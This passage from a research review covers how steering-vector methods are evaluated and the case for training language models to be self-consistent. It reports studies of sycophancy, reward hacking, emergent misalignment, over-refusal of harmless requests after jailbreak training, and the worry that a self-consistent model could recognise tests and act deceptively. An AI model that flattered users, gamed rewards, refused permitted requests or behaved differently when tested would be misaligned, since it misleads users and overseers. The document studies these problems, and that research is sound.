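| Sycophancy (CAA) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

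ITI did best, making true text more likely and false text less likely by about the same amount. Its directions came from TruthfulQA and the test used other questions, so the result is some evidence that ITI generalises. But the baseline model already gave most of the true continuations a higher probability than the false ones, which left little to correct. Subtracting the hallucination vector worked mainly by making false text less likely.

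Pres and colleagues report that adding the myopia vector, which was meant to make short-sighted answers more likely, lowered the likelihood of all the samples. Short-sighted answers fell by 0.02 and patient ones by 0.05, so the model must have given more probability to text outside the dataset. The gap between the two groups still moved by 0.03 in favour of short-sighted answers because they fell less. Adding the hallucination vector also moved the gap by 0.03, but it did so by slightly raising the likelihood of the wanted text and lowering that of the unwanted text. A test that recorded only the gap would have treated the two results as equal.

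The sycophancy row shows how the sycophancy vector affected a model's truthfulness, not whether it made the model more sycophantic. Panickssery and colleagues had suspected that sycophancy steering might make a model less truthful, so Pres and colleagues tested that vector on true and false statements. The score of (0.01, 0.01) means that it hardly affected truthfulness.

### Weaknesses of the test

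The authors admit that the continuations, which GPT-4 wrote, may be unnatural for Llama. They consider this less serious because they compare the same text before and after steering. This reasoning isn't fully convincing for myopia. If the vector made Llama give short-sighted answers in its own words, GPT-4's versions could become less likely even though the steering had worked. The model also never writes anything in this test, so the test only partly meets the demand for open-ended text.

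Second, the method does not cover the full distribution over next tokens and could miss cases where only the most likely token shows the behaviour.

The samples are also small. A quarter of 50 prompts is about a dozen texts of each kind, and the results table has no error bars, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The reference value depends on two texts per model, so one odd continuation could shift every score. The test also lacks a control with a random vector, which would be useful because the test selects extreme cases. A disturbance that only made the model worse at distinguishing texts might make the least likely texts more likely and the most likely texts less likely, which would count as success.

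All this weakens the claim that CAA performs worse than its developers reported. The two papers use different scales, so the new figures don't correct the earlier ones. The better evidence is that two of the CAA vectors, corrigibility and myopia, made the wanted text slightly less likely. That is a good reason to doubt the earlier success, but it comes from one small model at one steering strength.

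### Reliability and side effects

Other work by closely connected researchers reached similar conclusions. In November 2024, Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues cited the paper in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* as evidence that common metrics overestimate how well steering works, and thanked Pres for feedback. David Krueger co-wrote both pieces, so the post isn't an independent endorsement. It also draws on Tan and colleagues, who found that a vector's effect varied greatly between inputs and that some vectors failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2025 follow-up by Braun and colleagues, compared seven types of prompt for making the vectors. Vectors made with each type had the intended effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual examples.

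*A Sober Look* urges researchers to report the damage that steering does to a model's other abilities. The largest gap in the four requirements of Pres and colleagues is that they don't cover this damage, and much of the later work has concentrated on it. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, researchers steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The models kept their general abilities and still refused harmful requests in the standard tests, but they became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), which a test of only the target behaviour would have missed.

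Side effects are also hard to guess from the steering vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours in three models. Steering towards behaviour A sometimes strengthened behaviour B, while steering towards B weakened A. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of such effects, but a purpose-built forecasting method could predict many of them.

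Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, came closest to repeating the CAA experiments, testing the same seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and three other models. Raj chose the strongest setting that lowered scores by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three general ability tests, then tried it unchanged on new questions. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5% of the settings passed again on both behaviour and ability, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5. CAA also clearly beat random vectors, so its effect on multiple-choice answers is real. But the effects carried over unevenly to free text, as Pres and colleagues had warned, and some settings harmed abilities that the three tests did not cover.

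### The comparison with prompting

Pres and colleagues compared each steered model with the same model without steering. Someone choosing a method also needs to know whether steering works better than simply asking the model to behave differently. Li and colleagues had already found some evidence on this in 2023. On the original LLaMA-7B, showing the model example answers in the prompt scored 49.5% on their combined measure, compared with 43.5% for ITI and 51.4% for both together.

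AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, made this comparison on a large scale, using 500 concepts that a model had to work into its answers. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method can't score well by producing nonsense about the right topic. Prompting was much more effective than the steering methods.

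Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, disputed AxBench's poor rating of sparse autoencoders. These are networks that split a model's activations into many separate features, which researchers can label and use for steering. They found that with better labels, steering with these features came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but did not match prompting. They noted that the comparison with prompting may be unfair, since developers train chat models to follow prompts, and described steering as "*controlled* damage" to the model.

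*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, agrees with AxBench. It tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models with 15 metrics for the target concept, side effects and dependence on data. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. Stronger steering generally did more damage. Methods that learn their intervention through training tended to do better than those that, like CAA, only average activations. The tests used small models and mostly concepts, such as topics, that are easy to request in a prompt, so they provide less evidence about cases like the corrigibility example, where steering has to overcome the model's own instructions.

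### What researchers use instead of the Pres metric

The warning about multiple choice has had more influence than the metric. Papers that cite the work mostly cite its objection to artificial tests, and no major benchmark appears to have adopted the paired log-likelihood score. Nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of the score either. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) measures the change from the unsteered model, in line with the fourth requirement, but calculates it from the probability of a target option.

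Papers from 2026 give conflicting accounts of how researchers usually test steering. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), they still rely mainly on multiple choice. Three months later, *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) called open-ended text with a language model as judge "the standard setting". Recent papers on new methods give some support to the second view. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses AxBench's score, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) adds judged open-ended text to its multiple-choice tests because multiple choice does not represent real use.

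Judges read what the model writes, which the Pres test does not do, but they make mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that matched the requested concept but received a zero for it, although a small trial with students gave no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another. *Don't Lose Focus* added a multiple-choice test scored directly from the model's logits, partly to check that its results did not depend on a biased judge. A judge that sees only one answer per prompt can also miss the effect of steering, as in the car example, where a single sample did not show that steering had changed most of the likely answers.

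## The 2026 case for training models to be self-consistent

In their 2026 position paper, Pres and colleagues turn from testing models to training them. Developers score each answer separately, by comparing it with a reference text or giving it a reward, so the score does not depend on how the model answers related questions. The authors argue that this separate scoring is a shared cause of several failures that persist even in the largest models. Models shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe (sycophancy), often fail to conclude that B is A after learning that A is B (incomplete logical generalisation), and state wrong answers with confidence. The authors propose training on groups of related answers and rewarding the model when those answers are consistent with each other. They report no experiments, so the evidence has to come from other papers.

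### Scoring two answers together

The paper opens with an example about the flavour enhancer MSG. One user suggests that MSG is harmful and asks the model to confirm it, while another suggests that it is safe and asks the same. A sycophantic model agrees with both. Either reply could earn a high reward, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares them.

To measure this, the authors define a consistency function, φ. For two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ with answers *y*₁ and *y*₂:

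φ = −1 if *R*(*x*₁, *x*₂) holds but *S*(*y*₁, *y*₂) does not

φ = 0 otherwise

*R* is a relation between inputs, and *S* is the relation their answers should have when *R* holds. For sycophancy, *R* holds when the inputs ask the same question but reveal different user preferences, and *S* holds when the answers mean the same thing. Unrelated inputs score 0 because there is nothing to compare. The model is trained to raise the average of φ over its answers.

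Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with the user 80% of the time under either framing. Its two answers match if both are "harmful" or both are "safe":

P(match) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

E[φ] = 0.32 × 0 + 0.68 × (−1) = −0.68

A model that always answers "harmful" gets a perfect score of 0, even though the example treats "safe" as the correct answer. The function also penalises randomness. If a model ignores the user and answers "safe" 80% of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.68, so it averages −0.32 although it isn't sycophantic.

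The name is a little unfortunate, because researchers already used "self-consistency" for a method in which a model answers the same question many times and returns the most frequent answer. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* analyses this method, and *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* applies the idea to training by teaching a model to prefer its more consistent answers. Neither checks whether a model's answers agree across different versions of a question. The sycophantic model above would still agree with the user almost every time if it took a majority vote over a hundred answers.

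### Three ways to train for consistency

In the formulas below, *L*(*θ*) is an ordinary training objective for a model with weights *θ*, and higher is better. The strictest option is a hard constraint:

maximise *L*(*θ*) subject to E[φ] = 0

The preprint that Pres and colleagues released in March 2026 includes the "= 0", which the conference version omits. Normal training cannot easily enforce such a rule, so developers would apply it while the model runs by discarding answers that break it.

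A soft constraint turns inconsistency into a penalty of adjustable strength *λ*:

maximise *L*(*θ*) + *λ*E[φ]

Suppose human raters give 1 point when the model agrees with the user and 0 otherwise. A model that always agrees scores 1 − *λ*. A model that always answers "safe" agrees with half the users and scores 0.5, which is the higher score when *λ* exceeds 0.5. A model that always answers "harmful" also scores 0.5, so this objective does not favour the true answer. Developers can optimise a soft constraint by reinforcement learning, with φ as the reward.

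The last option, posterior regularization, moves the model towards the nearest consistent distribution of answers:

maximise *L*(*θ*) − min KL(*q* ‖ *p*_θ), over all *q* in *Q*

Here *p*_θ is the model's distribution over answers, *Q* is the set of distributions whose average φ is at least 0, and KL divergence measures how far *p*_θ is from *q*. Both versions of the paper print a plus sign before the KL term, which would reward the model for moving away from consistency. This report uses a minus sign, which matches the aim stated in an appendix: to find the closest consistent distribution and move the model towards it.

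In practice, researchers usually approximate this with one round of filtering. They sample answers, keep the consistent ones and fine-tune the model on them. In the MSG example, 32% of pairs remain after filtering. The answer is "harmful" in half of these and "safe" in the other half, so the retrained model would ignore the user and answer at random.

The result is different if the model favours one answer. Suppose it agrees with 90% of users who say that MSG is safe but only 70% of those who say it is harmful. Both answers are "safe" in 27% of pairs and "harmful" in 7%, so "safe" makes up 79% of the pairs that are kept. A second round would raise this to 94%. Filtering makes the model's more common answer even more common, which helps only if that answer is right.

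### Which answers should agree

Avoiding sycophancy is an example of instance-level consistency, which means consistency among a model's ordinary answers. It requires answers to stay the same, but in other cases a change in one answer should change another, as when a model learns a new fact. In the paper's example, a model trained to accept that "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. The paper's rule is that if two statements contradict each other, the model must judge one true and the other false.

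This rule is too strong because two contradictory statements can both be false, as these two are. Japan has had emperors since Meiji, and the Meiji era came after the feudal period. A model that correctly rejected both statements would score −1. A better rule would penalise a model only for accepting both.

Meta-level consistency is the match between a model's description of itself and what it does. To test this, researchers could ask the model to predict the result of the activation patching experiment with Paris and Rome, then run the experiment. Calibration works similarly. If a model gives itself a 90% chance of answering a question correctly but gets it right in only six of ten attempts, its description doesn't fit its behaviour. Someone has to supply the correct answers for this check, as the authors point out, so overconfidence is the failure on their list that fits the term "self-consistency"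 least well.

Training can change either what a model says about itself or what it does. If a model claims that it refuses a certain kind of request but complies, developers can train it to describe its behavior correctly or to refuse. The authors also suggest new uses, such as having a model look for its own weaknesses so that developers can fix them, or having it state the rule behind its predictions of planetary orbits.

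### Objections and replies

The proposal may only move the difficulty, because someone still has to choose φ and collect the related inputs. Pres and colleagues argue that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing the right answer, and that language models can do much of the judging. This is plausible for paraphrases and user opinions, but the Meiji rule shows that even experts can choose a φ that penalizes correct answers.

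Another worry is that a model could avoid contradicting itself by never committing to anything. The authors would combine consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness, or add it afterwards while limiting how far the model drifts from the original. This should prevent empty answers, but it does less to correct a model that is consistently wrong, especially if the people who reward it share the mistake.

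The authors concede that nobody yet knows when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes it harmfully rigid. They argue that a model that can explain itself reliably would be worth some loss of accuracy when the stakes are high. They also show that φ can require answers to differ, for example when users have stated different values and the question depends on those values.

The most serious objection concerns safety. A model trained to be consistent across many situations might develop a stable representation of itself, because that is a compact way to store "who I am". It could then more easily recognise when researchers are testing it, and behave strategically. The authors want developers to test such models for deception and situational awareness. They also think that a model trained to describe itself faithfully "might simply report its deceptive intent", but this assumes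 that the training has worked. They accept that consistent behaviour and explanations do not guarantee honesty.

### Experiments on sycophancy

Researchers had tested consistency training against sycophancy before the position paper appeared. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo multiple-choice questions and recorded its reasoning. They then added a hint to the questions that the user favoured a randomly chosen option, and fine-tuned the model to give its original reasoning. This method, BCT, does not require knowing the correct answers.

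Before training, a hint towards a wrong option made the model choose that option 23 percentage points more often. BCT cut this to 3 points. A control model, which the team trained on its own answers to prompts without hints, still shifted by 16 points. Across eight kinds of bias that were not in the training data, BCT lowered the average effect from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 for the control. BCT hardly changed the model's preference for answers in a certain position, perhaps because that bias involves no text that the model can learn to ignore.

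*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared BCT with a new method, activation consistency training (ACT). ACT trains a model so that its residual stream on a prompt with a hint matches the original model's residual stream on the same prompt without the hint. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested, and its accuracy without suggestions on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

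| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | After BCT | After ACT | MMLU: before | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

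Both methods clearly helped the Gemma models, with little downside. The gain was small for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most suggestions. The same team also used BCT against jailbreaks, where the downside was larger. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But in another test, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%, partly because of how the team chose the final model. This drop is some evidence for the objection about lost flexibility.

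Irpan and colleagues warned that the method could also make a model consistently unsafe, and trained against jailbreaks only on requests that the original model refused when asked directly. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied what happens when the original behaviour is bad. They applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, to 108 "model organisms", models deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. Some gamed the scoring of their tasks (reward hacking). Others gave harmful advice well beyond the narrow topic of their training (emergent misalignment), relied on misleading patterns in the data, or confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

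| Behaviour | Runs in which it became less common | Average change with ACT, in points | Average change with BCT, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Misleading patterns | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy usually got worse, although the increase with BCT was not statistically significant. Africa and Mani think their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their own models were often sycophantic even without a hint, so the answers used as training targets were often sycophantic too. They also suggest that sycophancy is a stable habit, which training for consistency reinforces, while reward hacking takes many forms that conflict with each other.

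A control supports part of this explanation. When the team trained each model on one unselected answer it had generated for each prompt, sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 points). Training on the answer in which the model was most confident raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and training on the model's revision of its own draft raised it by 7.8. But the control also reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment about as often as the consistency methods that generate training answers, so much of that benefit may come from further training rather than from consistency.

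The risk for ordinary chat models may be smaller than the title suggests. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in base Llama models but left it almost unchanged (−0.2) in the versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Pres and colleagues acknowledge in one sentence that the method can amplify sycophancy. Their argument would be stronger if they specified which behaviours are safe to make consistent.

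### Correct hints and new situations

The early experiments tested only wrong suggestions from users, but users are sometimes right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT and two newer methods. They then added hints to questions that the models got wrong without help, pointing to either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

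The φ for sycophancy rewards this, since it scores a model only on whether its answer stays the same. That matters little when a hint carries no information, but a user who suggests an answer often knows something. When Gupta and colleagues changed BCT's training targets to account for whether the hint was correct, the change mostly weakened the effect.

The training also carried over poorly to other prompt layouts. The team had placed every hint before the question. When they moved the hint to the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. The attention heads that carry a hint to the answer were still doing so. Resetting them to the values they had without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. DPO had similarly left the toxic neurons in place.

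These results count against the position paper's most ambitious prediction, that training on some kinds of consistency could teach a model to be consistent in general, much as instruction training teaches it to follow new instructions. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar result in moral reasoning. After a model was trained on its own ratings of its moral arguments, it changed its verdict half as often when a dilemma was presented differently. But when the same model had to judge pairs of arguments, its rate of flips rose from 29.9% to 38.5%. It also accepted the user's framing more readily, and sycophancy did not fall in any run. Nobody appears to have tried training on many kinds of consistency together, which is what Pres and colleagues have in mind.

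### Experiments on self-explanation

Most of the evidence for meta-level consistency comes from the position paper's own co-authors. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to predict the results of interpretability experiments. One task was to predict how activation patching would affect Qwen3-8B's answer, and another was to predict what Qwen would answer if the researchers removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right.

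| Model making the prediction | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen could barely explain itself before training, but afterwards it explained itself better than a different model with the same training could explain it. The paper concludes that models have some privileged access to their own workings. But the advantage may come from similarity between the model giving the explanation and the model being explained. In a third task, describing what features inside Llama-3.1-8B represent, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, a difference too small to matter.

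Strictly speaking, these models learned to describe an earlier version of themselves, because the training data came from the original models and fine-tuning then changed them. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that their models still often explained their current behaviour more faithfully than the old behaviour in the training data, as long as the two remained similar enough. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning helps such skills carry over to new kinds of questions, but does not establish what information the models use.

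That question matters because a description can be accurate for the wrong reason. Suppose a neuron usually activates strongly on city names. A model could learn to report a high value whenever it reads about a city, without using the neuron's value. φ would not reveal this problem, because it compares only the description and the behaviour. Tang, Kim and colleagues cite the position paper as part of their motivation in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026). They tested for this problem by overwriting a neuron's value and checking whether the model's report changed to match.

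After ordinary fine-tuning, models reported neurons' natural values accurately, but for many neurons, especially in late layers, their reports were unrelated to the overwritten values. Tang and colleagues then included overwritten values in the training, which fixed most of the problem and also made reports of natural values more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill did not extend to neurons or layers outside the training data, so developers would have to train a model on each part of its network they want it to report on.
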